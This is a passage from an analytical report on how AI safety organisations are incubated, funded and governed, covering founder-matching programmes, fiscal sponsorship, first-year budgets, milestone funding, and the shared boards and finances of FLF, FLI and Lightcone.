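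In a cohort, would-be founders look for an idea and a partner at the same time. Catalyze Impact planned to bring up to 20 people to London for its first programme, the *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program*, and match AI safety researchers with entrepreneurs and generalists. The danger is that nobody pairs up. BlueDot brought seven people to its office for five days and hoped to produce at least one pair of co-founders. By the first day, it could see that none of the seven would start something together. They were capable, but some had technical backgrounds and others came from policy, and they had signed up for a course that became an incubator after they arrived. They still produced six documents, each setting out a problem and a possible solution.

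For its second attempt, BlueDot recruited from its courses, which had drawn over 2,000 applications. *Announcing Incubator Week v2* promised a funding pitch on the last day. The current version, BlueDot's *Incubator Week*, mostly avoids the matching problem by asking people to bring a friend, colleague or existing co-founder. A successful pair can receive up to $200,000 within two weeks of pitching.

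AI Safety Founders, a community for people starting AI safety organisations, matches potential co-founders itself. At an evening event in San Francisco, it grouped fifty attendees by the problems they were working on, and in December 2026 it ran a two-week co-founding sprint there. The organiser writes in *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) that the team heard roughly a week before the start that it had funding, and it hadn't yet designed the programme. It announced the sprint everywhere it could and got five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. Emails to selected people worked much better and brought in the most capable participants. The team filled 30 places and had to turn good applicants away.

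That is the organiser's opinion of people who had not yet started, posted on 2 December, the day before the opening event. The sprint has no results yet, but it shows how quickly a team can assemble a cohort, and that even an open programme may end up relying on something close to headhunting.

The fourth route is to pay one person to find a project and found it. In 2023 XST sought donations on Manifund, a public crowdfunding website, to hire a founder in residence on a 12-month contract. This person would study a narrow area within existential risk and look for a project there that suited them. Rethink Priorities would provide a salary, a manager, expert advice and help with operations. It wanted to use the hire as a trial before deciding whether to run a larger programme.

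The team noted that it might support the founder poorly, that the founder might find nothing worth starting, or that the projects might launch and then fail. Austin Chen, who later started Surplus, questioned the approach itself. Venture capital firms do hire founders in residence, but he knew of no breakout technology company that had begun this way, and he had heard that a Y Combinator batch of founders without ideas went badly. Snodin replied that non-profits might be different and that the team would learn more from a trial than from further theorising. He had at least one interested candidate but could not share a name. XST would have learned less from a trial with one person than he implied, since a failure could have been due to the model, the person or the area they chose.

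BlueDot has tried something similar on a smaller scale. It gave one prospective founder a small grant and worked with them for eight weeks on what a new organisation should do. BlueDot suggested the general subject of oligarchies that rely on AI, and the founder settled on lock-in, the danger that a harmful state of affairs becomes very hard to reverse. The founder set up Formation Research as a result and is now recruiting a team to study secret loyalties in AI systems, according to *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things*. Constellation runs a six-month Founders Residency in Berkeley, but it is for three to six teams that are already building something.

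| Route | Cost | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headhunting for a chosen idea | Staff time to develop the idea and approach people; the LE project contacted 50 people about 15 ideas | About four months planned at CEA, but years if the right person doesn't appear | Nobody suitable wants the project, or the idea isn't ready for them |
| Open call | 213 staff hours to select 13 people at Charity Entrepreneurship, before the programme itself | Five selection stages, then a two-month programme | Plenty of applicants, but none with the rare knowledge a project needs |
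| Cohort | About $80,000 for the LE project's ten part-time fellows | Five days at BlueDot, two weeks for the AI Safety Founders sprint, ten weeks at the LE project | Capable people find no partner, or no idea that funders trust |
| Founder in residence | A year's pay for one person, plus travel and management; XST published no total | Up to 12 months before a launch | The year ends without a project worth founding |

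The figures cover different things, so they can't be compared to find which route produces an organisation most cheaply. For example, the 213 hours at Charity Entrepreneurship leave out training and seed money, while the fellowship's $80,000 includes stipends. But the routes do differ in how they spread risk, since a cohort divides its money among many people, most of whom may never found anything, while a residency spends a whole year's money on one person.

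### Choosing the idea or the founder first

An incubator that chooses the idea first may find no founder who believes in it. Ambitious Impact estimates that a charity that persuades governments and food companies to cut salt could save a year of healthy life for about $1 in Indonesia, which would make it one of the most cost-effective ideas it has assessed. It offered the idea to participants in five consecutive programmes without finding the right founders. It concluded that the charity needed someone who already knew food policy, and began recruiting specifically for that idea.

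Five failures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If the idea had a 20% chance of finding a founder in each round, it would still go unclaimed in all five about a third of the time. At 50%, that would happen only about 3% of the time. So the odds were probably low, but the cause could be something other than a lack of specialists. Ambitious Impact's *CEIP Sept 2026* (2026) mentions other reasons ideas go unclaimed. Participants may not notice a problem such as high blood pressure, which mostly affects older people in middle-income countries. Someone's best potential co-founder may prefer another idea, and a group can talk itself into or out of one.

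Choosing the founder first can leave a good person with a weak idea. In 2021, Charity Entrepreneurship was admitting about 20 people a year, and only around two of them came with their own idea. Most applicants' ideas were weaker than the ones its researchers recommended. The LE project's fellows also chose their own ideas, and only three of the seven groups received an offer of any kind.

Founders who accept someone else's idea may not understand it well enough. The LE team found people fairly open to being nudged towards particular projects, "for better or worse", and it worried about incubators that encouraged people to work on ideas they didn't understand. Someone who applies to lead a project after one email has shown interest, but may not have the conviction to keep going when the project gets difficult.

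In a field experiment reported in *Organizing Entrepreneurial Teams*, Boss, Dahlander and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 939 students on a start-up course to choose their idea, their teammates, both or neither. The teams then developed and pitched a business. According to ESMT Berlin's *Entrepreneurs perform better if able to choose ideas OR team members*, teams that could choose either their idea or their members did better than teams that could choose both. An earlier summary of the experiment, *The Effect of Choosing Teams and Ideas on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that teams that chose their idea but not their members did best.

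This somewhat supports incubators that match co-founders but leave them a real choice of project. It counts somewhat against BlueDot's current practice of asking people to bring a friend and then choose an idea. But students pitching on a course have much less at stake than founders leaving their jobs, and a good pitch is weak evidence that two people will still work well together after three years.

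Ambitious Impact is trying a compromise in its programme for animal charities, which starts in February 2027. Its researchers choose problems that funders and industry want someone to solve, but don't give founders a narrowly specified solution. After eight weeks of training and matching, founders get three paid months to work out what to do before pitching for funding. XST's founder in residence would have had similar freedom within an area, but without a co-founder. The compromise suits catastrophic risk fairly well, because specialists told the LE team that the most promising ideas depended on who was available to carry them out. But it costs more than handing over a finished plan, and the incubator has to be willing to fund the person and then turn down the project.

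### Testing a founder before committing

Selectors can ask a candidate to do a sample of the work. In 2019 Charity Entrepreneurship set two test tasks of roughly three to five hours each and held two interviews. Interview scores correlated with acceptance at about 0.59, and task scores at about 0.47. These correlations measure how closely the selectors followed their own scores, not whether the people they accepted became better founders than those they rejected.

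The results do suggest that interviews and tasks measured different things. Scores in the two interviews correlated at 0.62, but interview and task scores correlated at only about 0.2. Using both therefore gives a selector more information than either alone, provided both measure something that matters.

Two years later, Charity Entrepreneurship's *Most Common Reasons People Do Not Get Into the CE Program* (2021) went further, claiming that test tasks "pretty consistently" predict who does well in the programme. The organisation adjusted its selection each year by comparing applicants' scores with the charities they later founded, but it gave no figures to support the claim. The claim is also about performance in a two-month course, which is different from running a successful charity.

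References can reveal what a short task can't, such as how someone behaves when a project goes badly. At Charity Entrepreneurship, a negative reference or signs that a candidate was difficult to work with could rule out even a finalist. Theory of Change Makers also asked about motives and watched for resentment, ego and a need for power. Neither has published evidence that these checks predict success, but the checks may still be worth doing to avoid the worst cases.

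A written plan tests how a candidate reasons. Charity Entrepreneurship gave applicants with their own idea one page to argue that the idea deserved more research, and BlueDot planned to use written problem statements to decide whom to interview. But the plan may soon change, as when Formation Research moved from working on lock-in to working on secret loyalties. In that case, a selector would have learned more from how the founder argued than from what the plan proposed.

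Co-founders can also try working together before they commit. Catalyze Impact has participants do this online through joint projects, and BlueDot gives pairs five days on a real problem. BlueDot reports that its 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from outside funders. That is encouraging, but BlueDot selected promising people, and it doesn't say how much a similar group would have raised without the week. Funders may also favour the same traits as BlueDot, even if those traits don't predict a useful organisation.

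Better evidence would take years to collect. An incubator would have to keep every candidate's scores, follow the people it rejected as well as those it accepted, and decide in advance what counts as success. Small cohorts also make estimates imprecise. If Charity Entrepreneurship had found a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and later success among its 13 participants in 2019, the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from about zero to 0.8. Several incubators would need to pool their records to get a much more precise estimate.

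For now, trials are more convincing as a way to rule people out than to choose them. BlueDot saw within a day that its first seven participants would not found anything together, and it is much better to learn that in a week than after two people have left their jobs.

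## Funding and supporting a project until it stands alone

A founder who agrees to start a project usually has no bank account, payroll or board. An accelerator can supply these for a while, together with the first money, but the founder eventually has to manage without its help. The table shows the usual order of the work, but the stages overlap, and many founders start hiring before they have settled legal arrangements.

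| Stage | What the accelerator provides | What the founder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | A few months' pay, advice, access to possible users | Test the assumption most likely to sink the project |
| Design of the institution | A draft mission, advice on whether to form a charity or a company, candidates for the board | Decide what the organisation will and won't do, and who can overrule its director |
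| Seed money | A first grant, or an introduction to someone who may make one | Write a budget and keep to it |
| Legal home | A fiscal sponsor, or help with setting up a legal entity | Read the agreement before signing, including the terms for leaving |
| Payroll and compliance | Bookkeeping, employment contracts, tax filings | Approve spending and report to donors on how the project used their money |
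| Hiring | Help with advertisements and interviews, referrals | Choose the staff and manage them |
| Later funders | Introductions and a reference | Secure the next grant before the first runs out |
| Exit | Transfer of accounts, records and remaining money | Take over the administration or pay someone else to do it |

Few accelerators provide every kind of support in the table. Aguirre told Filan that FLF's work runs from design to early operational support. Constellation, whose Berkeley building houses more than 25 organisations, runs a Founders Residency that gives up to four people from each participating organisation desks, regular meetings with a staff member, help with hiring and introductions to funders. The residency doesn't provide money, fiscal sponsorship or back-office help, and Constellation expects most teams to have some funding already. Teams can take part in other programmes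 at the same time, so a founder could get a desk from Constellation, money from another organisation and fiscal sponsorship from a third.

### Paying people to run pilots

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) covered the earliest stage with its 2025 fellowship on AI for human reasoning, which paid people to build prototypes of AI tools. The fellowship ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October. The posting, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, invited applications from professionals, entrepreneurs and people early in their careers from any country. Fellows could work in a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area and discuss their projects with experts from related fields. At the end, FLF would invite people to present their work to possible funders, including FLF itself.

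The stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 were high for a programme of this kind. They come to about $2,100 to $4,200 a week, while MATS, the research training programme, pays $1,250 a week plus housing in Berkeley, according to Larkin. At FLF's rates, someone with a good job could afford to leave it for a summer, which may matter more when recruiting founders than students.

Twelve weeks is enough to find out whether a tool works technically, but it is a short time to learn whether it will change how officials or negotiators make decisions. Many such tools are likely to fail at the latter, so a fellow with a promising prototype would need money for a second, longer trial with real users.

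The timing makes this difficult because some grantmakers take about three months to review an application. A fellow who first met a funder at the closing presentation in October might not have had an answer until January, with no stipend in between. FLF could cover this gap itself, and after 12 weeks it would know the fellow's work better than any outside funder. But if FLF supported only some fellows, it could hurt the others' chances, since other funders might assume that it had seen a problem. Start-up founders face the same difficulty when an early investor declines to invest again.

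The Generator Residency is a three-month programme in Berkeley for generalists who recruit, organise and manage rather than do research. Constellation runs it with Kairos, an organisation founded in mid-2024 to bring more talented people into AI safety. The first cohort, in summer 2026, had 27 residents. The programme advertised a stipend of $6,000 a month, free housing and travel, and project budgets.

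Most of the residents describe their own work in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Several were starting programmes for people who might move into the field:

- Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised Lateral Workshop, a free three-day event for experienced professionals in areas such as law, finance and cybersecurity. They scheduled it for September and planned to keep supporting the participants afterwards.
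- Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis planned the Longitude DC Intensive, an eight-day course in Washington for 15 technical specialists considering a move into policy.
- Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons, a directory in which AI safety organisations share information about their applicants, with the applicants' consent. He had finished the core of the platform and was preparing a pilot with MATS, Constellation and Kairos.
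- Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers at AI safety organisations, most of whom had learned the job by trial and error, and turned what he heard into a series of workshops.

Many of the other residents worked for somebody else's organisation. Matt Handzel became chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who was starting a new organisation, and spent most of his time on recruiting. Two residents proofread and tested the website for a publication by the AI Futures Project. Sean Ahrens helped Constellation prepare to relaunch its own incubator. This kind of work can help a young organisation that has money but nobody to recruit staff. Because many residents did such work, the 27 of them produced far fewer than 27 new projects.

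The residents wrote their accounts in the middle of the summer, when much of the work was still only planned. By 4 November, Larkin had listed two programmes that came out of the residency, Longitude and M3. Fernando Smith had been developing M3 as a "mentorless matching platform" for AI security, while Larkin described it as a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. If both descriptions are accurate, M3 changed a good deal within a few months, as a pilot should be free to do. The listing shows that the programmes exist, but it is too early to say whether either has changed anyone's career.

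### How CARMA became an organisation

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), FLF's first full launch, is an example of what can follow a pilot. Richard Mallah founded and leads it. He had joined FLI in 2014 and stayed on part-time as its principal AI safety strategist. During the financial crisis, he was in charge of risk-management systems at the asset manager BlackRock.

Aguirre didn't tell Filan how much money CARMA received or how much of its design came from FLF. FLF probably found a leader quickly, since there was a suitable person at its sister organisation. Few accelerators can count on finding a leader that way more than once.

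FLF helped launch CARMA, but CARMA is legally a project of Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs (SEE), an American public charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave CARMA a grant for general support, which it could spend on any part of its work, according to FLI's *2025 Grants*. CARMA still depended in part on the related organisations that had created it, and Aguirre was one of its three advisers.

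CARMA's *Our Team*, which carries a 2024 copyright date, lists 12 staff, including Mallah and an executive assistant. The group could do less work than 12 full-time staff, because several had other jobs or were studying. One researcher also held a post at the University of Cambridge, another worked on AI scenarios for a different organisation, and a third was taking a master's degree. Hiring part-time staff can give a new research group specialised knowledge without the expense of full salaries, and fewer people lose their only income if funding falls short. But the founder has to coordinate people whose main commitments may be elsewhere.

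CARMA's largest areas of work are risk assessment and policy. The risk assessment team models how a particular AI capability could lead, step by step, to global harm. Another team uses game theory to study how advanced AI might change relations between states and companies. CARMA also studies what determines whether people use a new capability constructively or destructively. For its policy work, CARMA advertised in *Join Our Team* for someone to find gaps in American civil defence and law and advise federal and state governments on changes.

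CARMA later advertised for a *Senior Technical Specialist, AI Risk Assessment*, at $140,000 to $220,000 a year, to do original research and check the quality of the team's other work. The vacancy suggests how the organisation was developing, because a founder can read every draft by three researchers but needs someone to share that job once several teams are working on different subjects.

### Fiscal sponsorship in practice

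Fiscal sponsorship takes two common forms, which divide legal responsibility differently. In the fuller form, the project is not a separate legal entity. The sponsor employs the staff, signs the contracts, owns the equipment and answers for any debts or lawsuits. The founder runs the project from day to day, but the sponsor's board has final authority.

In the lighter form, the founder sets up a separate legal entity that does not yet have charitable status. The sponsor receives donations and passes them on to the entity as grants. The entity employs its own staff and carries its own liabilities, so the founder needs insurance and somebody to run the payroll. In both forms, American tax rules require the sponsor to ensure that the project spends the money on charitable purposes. A sponsor that acted only as a channel for donations would risk its own charitable status.

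CARMA seems to have the fuller form of sponsorship. Its job ads name the employer as "CARMA/SEE", and CARMA tells applicants that its sponsor can employ only people authorized to work in the United States. Others would have to be independent contractors on particular projects. The advertised benefits are for American employees, and CARMA can't sponsor visas.

Such terms can shape an organisation from the start. For example, a sponsor may be able to pay a co-founder in London only as a contractor. The co-founder would then have to arrange their own tax and pension, and could have fewer rights if the project closed. It is better to find this out before choosing the sponsor.

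Sponsors usually charge a percentage of the project's income, commonly 5% to 10%. Some sponsors charge more for government grants because of the extra reporting. The fee normally covers accounting, payroll and tax filings, but it may not cover insurance, legal advice on unusual contracts or the cost of hiring abroad, so a sponsor with a lower fee can cost more overall.

A policy group should also ask a potential sponsor about lobbying. American charities can do only a limited amount, and in the fuller form of sponsorship the project's lobbying counts towards the sponsor's limit. A sponsor with many projects that lobby may have little of its limit left for another.

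The *Founder Toolkit* lists seven fiscal sponsors for AI safety founders. They differ in how long they expect a project to stay. SparkWell describes itself as a temporary home where projects can test ideas and build their own operations before they become independent. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative supports research groups, especially at universities, and these groups may never need to become separate organisations.

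To leave the fuller form of sponsorship, a founder typically sets up a new non-profit, appoints a board, obtains charitable status and opens a bank account, which often takes several months. The sponsor then pays any outstanding bills and transfers the remaining money, contracts and intellectual property. Donors who gave money for a specific purpose may have to agree to the transfer, and the staff need contracts with the new employer. The money has to go to an organisation that can lawfully use it for the same charitable purpose, such as the new charity or another sponsor, and not to the founder. If no such organisation exists, the sponsor normally keeps the money and spends it on similar work.

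An independent project has to pay for its own accounts, payroll, audits and legal advice. If these would cost $80,000 a year and a sponsor charges 8% of the project's income, sponsorship is cheaper until that income reaches $1 million. Projects below that level usually leave because they want more control, for instance when the sponsor is slow to approve contracts or won't accept a particular kind of work. A project can be well established without its own legal entity. CARMA, for example, was still a sponsored project in 2025, when it had a director and several research teams.

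### A first-year budget

The following illustrative budget is for a project with two founders, who start on 1 January, and one researcher, who joins on 1 April. A fiscal sponsor employs all three and keeps 8% of the project's income.

| Item | How the cost arises | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two founders | $108,000 each | $216,000 |
| One researcher | $8,000 a month for nine months | $72,000 |
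| Payroll taxes and benefits | 20% of salaries | $57,600 |
| Office and software | $800 per person a month | $26,400 |
| Travel, insurance and outside advice | $2,400 a month | $28,800 |
| Laptops and recruitment | Paid in the first three months | $9,200 |
| **Cost before the sponsor's fee** | | **$410,000** |
| Sponsor's fee | 8% of income | $35,700 |
| **Money to raise** | | **$445,700** |

The salaries are modest for the field. Paying all three people $140,000, the bottom of the range in CARMA's job posting, would add $116,400 before the sponsor's fee.

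Suppose the accelerator provides $300,000 at the start. The sponsor takes $24,000, which leaves $276,000. The founders spend $86,000 in the first three months, including the laptops and recruitment. From April, with the researcher on the payroll, the project costs $36,000 a month.

| Date | Money left | What must have happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $276,000 | The sponsor has signed the agreement and received the grant |
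| End of March | $190,000 | The founders have applied to the next funder |
| End of June | $82,000 | The next funder has committed, or the founders start closing the project |
| End of August | $10,000 | The next grant has arrived |

The money runs out in the second week of September. Closing the project would take time, because staff need notice and somebody has to finish the accounts. If the founders set aside two months' costs, or $72,000, for this, they need a firm commitment from another funder by the end of June. If the review takes three months, they must apply by the end of March.

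At that point the project is only three months old and the researcher hasn't started. The founders have to ask for more money based on the pilot and whatever the two of them have done since January. That is a good reason to finish a pilot before the first large grant. An accelerator's introductions are also most useful at this stage, since a funder who already knows the founders may be able to decide faster.

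Constellation offers to introduce residents without funding to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. In this example, a $250,000 grant would leave $230,000 after the sponsor's fee and keep the project going until about the third week of March. A full second year at the same size would require almost $470,000. The founders might have to look for a third grant soon after receiving the second, unless they raised more than they immediately needed.

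They could also wait to hire the researcher until the second grant arrived. The original money would then last until mid-November, about two months longer. But they would have less to show the next funder, particularly if the researcher was supposed to do most of the technical work. Giving $400,000 at the start would solve the problem more directly, but the accelerator would have to commit more money before it knew whether the project was any good.

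### Milestones and instalments

An accelerator can limit that risk by paying in instalments, which grantmakers often call tranches. It agrees on milestones with the founder in advance, reviews the project on a set date, and pays the next instalment only if the project has met those milestones. The agreement should also state what would count as failure and end the project, because after a year's work founders and funders can nearly always think of a reason to continue.

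The benefit depends on how well the review separates good projects from weak ones. An accelerator with ten projects, four of which deserve to continue, could give each project $300,000 at once. Or it could pay each $100,000, review them in the third month and pay the other $200,000 to those that pass. The figures in this table are illustrative averages.

| Method | Good projects that continue | Weak projects that continue | Total cost | Cost per good project |
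|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the money at once | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | $3 million | $750,000 |
| Instalments, with an accurate review | 3.2 of 4 | 1.8 of 6 | $2 million | $625,000 |
| Instalments, with a misleading review | 2.4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | $2.08 million | $867,000 |

With an accurate review, the accelerator loses some good projects but saves a third of its money, which it can spend on others. If the review is misleading, the accelerator still spends less, but it pays more for each good project than it would have without any review. If 30% of weak projects pass, at least 62% of good ones must pass for paying in instalments to be worthwhile. This calculation leaves out any harm that weak projects would do if they continued, which would make stopping them more valuable. It also assumes that projects close if they fail the review, though good ones might find money elsewhere.

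The main argument against milestones is that they can make the review misleading. Founders who need to pass in three months will work on what they can show by then. Workshop organisers can report attendance almost immediately, but it might take a year or more to learn whether attendees changed careers and did useful work afterwards. A policy group can publish a paper on schedule, but gaining the trust of officials may matter more, and it is slow and hard to document. Economists call this the multitask problem. When a job has several parts and pay depends on the parts that are easy to measure, people neglect the rest.

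This argument is strongest for projects whose benefits are slow or uncertain, as is usual in reducing catastrophic risk. It is weaker when the milestone would answer the founders' most important question. Talent Commons, for example, depends on organisations agreeing to share information about their applicants. The number of names in the directory would mean little if Kairos had supplied most of them. A better milestone would be several separate organisations contributing data and at least one hiring somebody through the directory. If organisations refused to take part, the founder would want to know soon, regardless of what the funder thought.

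Instalments also make hiring harder. In the budget above, $100,000 would cover barely three months, so the founders couldn't promise the researcher a job in April before passing the review. People with good alternatives are the most likely to refuse short commitments, as one team of LE project fellows did, and they are often the people an accelerator most wants. A first instalment covering six months, with the review in the fourth month, would cost more but leave time to tell staff whether their jobs will continue.

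Another option is to separate advice from money. Constellation reviews each team in its Founders Residency at around month four, looking at what has changed and what the organisation needs next. Since Constellation doesn't fund the teams, founders have less reason to hide a failed experiment from it than from a funder who is about to decide on $200,000. But a review that doesn't affect funding can't stop a weak project if the founders want to carry on. An accelerator that funds its own projects could ask an outside adviser to run the candid review, while setting a few firm conditions for funding itself.

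The funding conditions should also cover harm, and the accelerator should be able to enforce them without waiting for a review date. If an AI incident hotline began to spread dangerous methods, the accelerator would need to act within days. Withholding the next instalment would achieve little while the project still had several months' money in the bank. A fiscal sponsor that holds the project's money and employs its staff could freeze spending at once. After the project became an independent charity, that decision would normally fall to its own board, which is a good reason to choose board members willing to overrule the founder.

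## Parent bodies, sister organisations and conflicts of interest

A project with its own board can refuse an accelerator's advice. The accelerator also has a board, or works under another organisation's, and its members can replace the accelerator's director, redirect its money or end its work. Some of them may also sit on the boards of the projects the accelerator supports.

### Three ways to house an accelerator

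| Arrangement | Who appoints the leader | Who holds the money | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sister organisation, such as FLF beside FLI | The accelerator's board, which may share most of its members with the sister's | The accelerator, sometimes with a related foundation behind it | The accelerator's board |
| Team inside a larger institute, such as XST at Rethink Priorities | The institute's managers | The institute | The institute's managers or board |
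| Independent accelerator with outside funders | Its own board | The accelerator, often only a year or two's worth at a time | Its board, or its main funders if they stop paying |

XST was not a separate legal entity, so Rethink Priorities could switch it to incubation by reassigning four researchers, and could have reassigned them back just as easily. The Special Projects team could act as fiscal sponsor, so founders didn't need to find one elsewhere.

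An independent accelerator has to find those services itself and keep persuading funders to pay for them, but no parent organisation can reassign its staff. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project had a similar arrangement. Neither its funder nor its sponsor closed it, but when its founders left, there was no larger staff from which to replace them.

### Who controls FLF

FLF is formally independent of FLI. In its first tax return, for 2022, which the charity-data site Siviq reproduces, FLF reported that it had no members, that nobody outside the board elected its directors, and that its decisions needed no outside approval. FLI therefore has no formal power to appoint FLF's directors or shut it down.

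In practice the same people ran both. They also ran the Lightcone Foundation, a grantmaker set up in 2022. Its first return is available from Siviq as well. The table compares those two boards with FLI's board in 2024.

| Person | FLF, 2022 | Lightcone, 2022 | FLI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre | President from 30 October; secretary | Secretary | Executive director and board member |
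| Max Tegmark | President until 30 October | President | President |
| Mihaela Chita-Tegmark | Treasurer | Treasurer | Secretary |
| Jaan Tallinn | Director | Director | Director |
| Victoria Krakovna | Not on the board | Not on the board | Director |

Tegmark, a physicist who founded FLI with Aguirre and others, is married to Chita-Tegmark. FLF and Lightcone had the same four directors in 2022, but FLF counted all four as independent and Lightcone counted only one. The tax form's definition of independence excludes directors who draw a salary from the charity or a related organisation. Lightcone reported that FLI had paid Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark, while FLF reported no such pay. Lightcone's count is a better guide to how much outside scrutiny these boards provided.

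American tax law places stricter rules on private foundations, which usually get their money from a few donors, than on public charities. A charity with one dominant donor can avoid becoming a private foundation if it exists to support a public charity. FLI and Lightcone both have this status, and both name FLF as the charity they support. So FLI, although eight years older and much better known, is legally FLF's supporting organisation. FLI and Lightcone chose a form of support that requires common control, and both reported sharing a majority of directors with FLF.

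FLI lobbies, runs media campaigns and makes grants, while FLF starts organisations, but the two share people and expenses. According to FLI's 2024 return, also on Siviq, Aguirre worked 38 hours a week for FLI, which would have left him little time for FLF in a normal working week. FLI's audited accounts for 2025, published as Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*, show that FLF owed FLI $959,308 at the end of that year, mostly or wholly for payroll and other costs that FLI had paid on its behalf. FLI in turn owed FLF $430,343 for consultants whom FLF had paid.

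Related organisations owe FLI money under a cost-sharing agreement. These amounts are debts, not grants, and their total rose from about $136,000 at the end of 2023 to $551,000 a year later and $1.13 million at the end of 2025.

### Buterin's gift

Almost all the money behind this group of organisations seems to come from one donation. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI a large holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. FLI's *Finances* page describes the gift as unconditional and Buterin as its largest donor by far. FLI took in less than $500,000 in 2020. In 2021 it recorded $670.5 million in contributions and lost $123.6 million on asset sales, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax returns, *Future Of Life Institute*.

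| Year | Gifts FLI received | FLI's total spending | FLI's net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

The money left FLI in 2022, when it gave away $372.7 million and lost another $150.8 million on its investments. Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* gives these figures but does not name the recipients. Lightcone received $162.6 million that year, all from related organisations. FLI was almost certainly the source, since FLF spent nothing in 2022 and FLI was the only related organisation known to have that much. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile for grant seekers, names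 FLI as the giver but dates the grant to 2025. That date must be wrong, because FLI's grants in 2025 totalled only $26.7 million.

At the end of 2022 Lightcone held $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities. It had also put $10 million into a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which the donor recommends grants. Related organisations gave FLI $21.05 million in 2024, and Lightcone gave it $45.2 million in 2025. If Lightcone also supplied the 2024 money, it returned $66.2 million to FLI in two years, or 45% of what it held at the end of 2022.

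In its *Annual Report 2024*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) puts its income for the year at about $85,000 and says it covered the rest of its costs from its endowment. Its audited accounts record that transfer as income, because the endowment belongs to a legally separate foundation. A reader of the annual report could reasonably think FLI had a large reserve of its own, but it began 2024 with $1.2 million.

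### Grants from FLI to FLF

The wiki page *Future of Life Foundation* lists grants from FLI to FLF of $25.0 million in 2022, $15.7 million in 2023 and $18.1 million in 2024.

The last two are impossible because FLI's grants to all organisations came to $9.2 million in 2023 and $7.3 million in 2024, according to its *Audited Financial Statements*. An earlier version of the 2023 accounts gave $9.9 million, which is still far too little. FLI's 2024 return lists its grants to American organisations, and FLF isn't among them, although Impala names FLI as one of FLF's funders that year. FLF may have received sums like these from someone else.

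FLI's tax form may have contributed to the wiki's mistake. Because FLI is legally FLF's supporting organisation, it reported all of its 2024 spending, $17.4 million, as support for FLF, although most of that paid for FLI's own staff, campaigns and grants to others. Anyone compiling grants automatically could easily misread this entry, but the amount doesn't match the wiki's figure, so the mistake may have arisen another way.

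The 2022 figure is much better supported. FLF reported receiving $25,025,000 that year and spending none of it. The public copy of the return withholds the donor's name, but new charities of FLF's type must also calculate how much they received from large donors in excess of 2% of their total support. FLF reported $24,524,282, exactly what the amount would be if one donor gave the full $25,025,000.

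That donor was probably FLI. Impala and the wiki both name it, and FLI was giving away hundreds of millions of dollars at the time. But in the same return, FLF listed FLI as a related organisation and answered "no" to whether it had received a gift from one. Either FLF made a mistake on the form or the money came from another rich donor. If the money came from FLI, it was almost certainly Buterin's, as FLI had only $2.4 million in net assets before his gift. At the end of 2022, FLF held the money in its own accounts, nearly all of it as savings.

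### What an accelerator gains from a rich relative

FLF's main advantage is that it can hold its money for years without having to show quick results. It had $25 million before it spent anything, while XST had to appeal for donations to hire a single founder in residence.

Patient funding has not obviously led to more organisations. FLF hoped to help create three to five a year, but about two years after receiving the money it had fully launched only one. It may have been right to wait for better ideas, though a funder reviewing it every year would at least have asked why it had launched so few.

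A gift with no conditions also protects an organisation if the donor changes his mind. In March 2026 Buterin said he was no longer closely aligned with FLI, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, an item in a cryptocurrency exchange's news feed. He had expected FLI to cash out no more than $10 million to $25 million of the tokens, but it raised around $500 million. He objected that FLI had moved from a broad programme on existential risk to cultural and political campaigning about AI, but he no longer had any control over the money. An accelerator funded by annual grants could have to close within months if its main donor publicly broke with it.

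Related organisations can also share staff. Richard Mallah kept a part-time post at FLI while leading CARMA, and Renan Araujo ran Condor Camp's early stages while at Rethink Priorities. This lets a parent provide staff before a project can hire its own, which is when founders find it hardest to recruit.

The value of a parent's reputation is less certain. Aguirre told Filan that FLI had testified in the US Congress, taken part in the debate over the EU's AI law, and sometimes helped other organisations with communications. Those contacts would be useful to a new policy group. But he also said that FLI could once bring the heads of the leading AI laboratories together, and that this no longer really happens, mainly because they have become rivals. FLI's name may therefore help a founder who needs a meeting with a legislator more than one who needs the companies' cooperation.

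### What it loses

People who work together for years tend to overlook the same things. By late 2024 FLI had narrowed its attention to AI, and worked on nuclear and biological dangers mostly where they overlapped with AI. Buterin criticised this change, and also thought that safeguards built into AI models and into tools for making biological material were too fragile to rely on. Someone who agreed with him would have had few ways to press the point from inside, since the same four people formed the whole board of FLF and most of FLI's.

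FLF's choices are some evidence against a strong version of this worry, since it took over Wise Ancestors, which has little to do with AI. But Wise Ancestors began with FLI's money, so this is better evidence that the group has broad interests than that it is willing to consider outsiders' ideas. Rethink Priorities had a similar problem, because its XST researchers shared assumptions about AI that shaped their list of projects.

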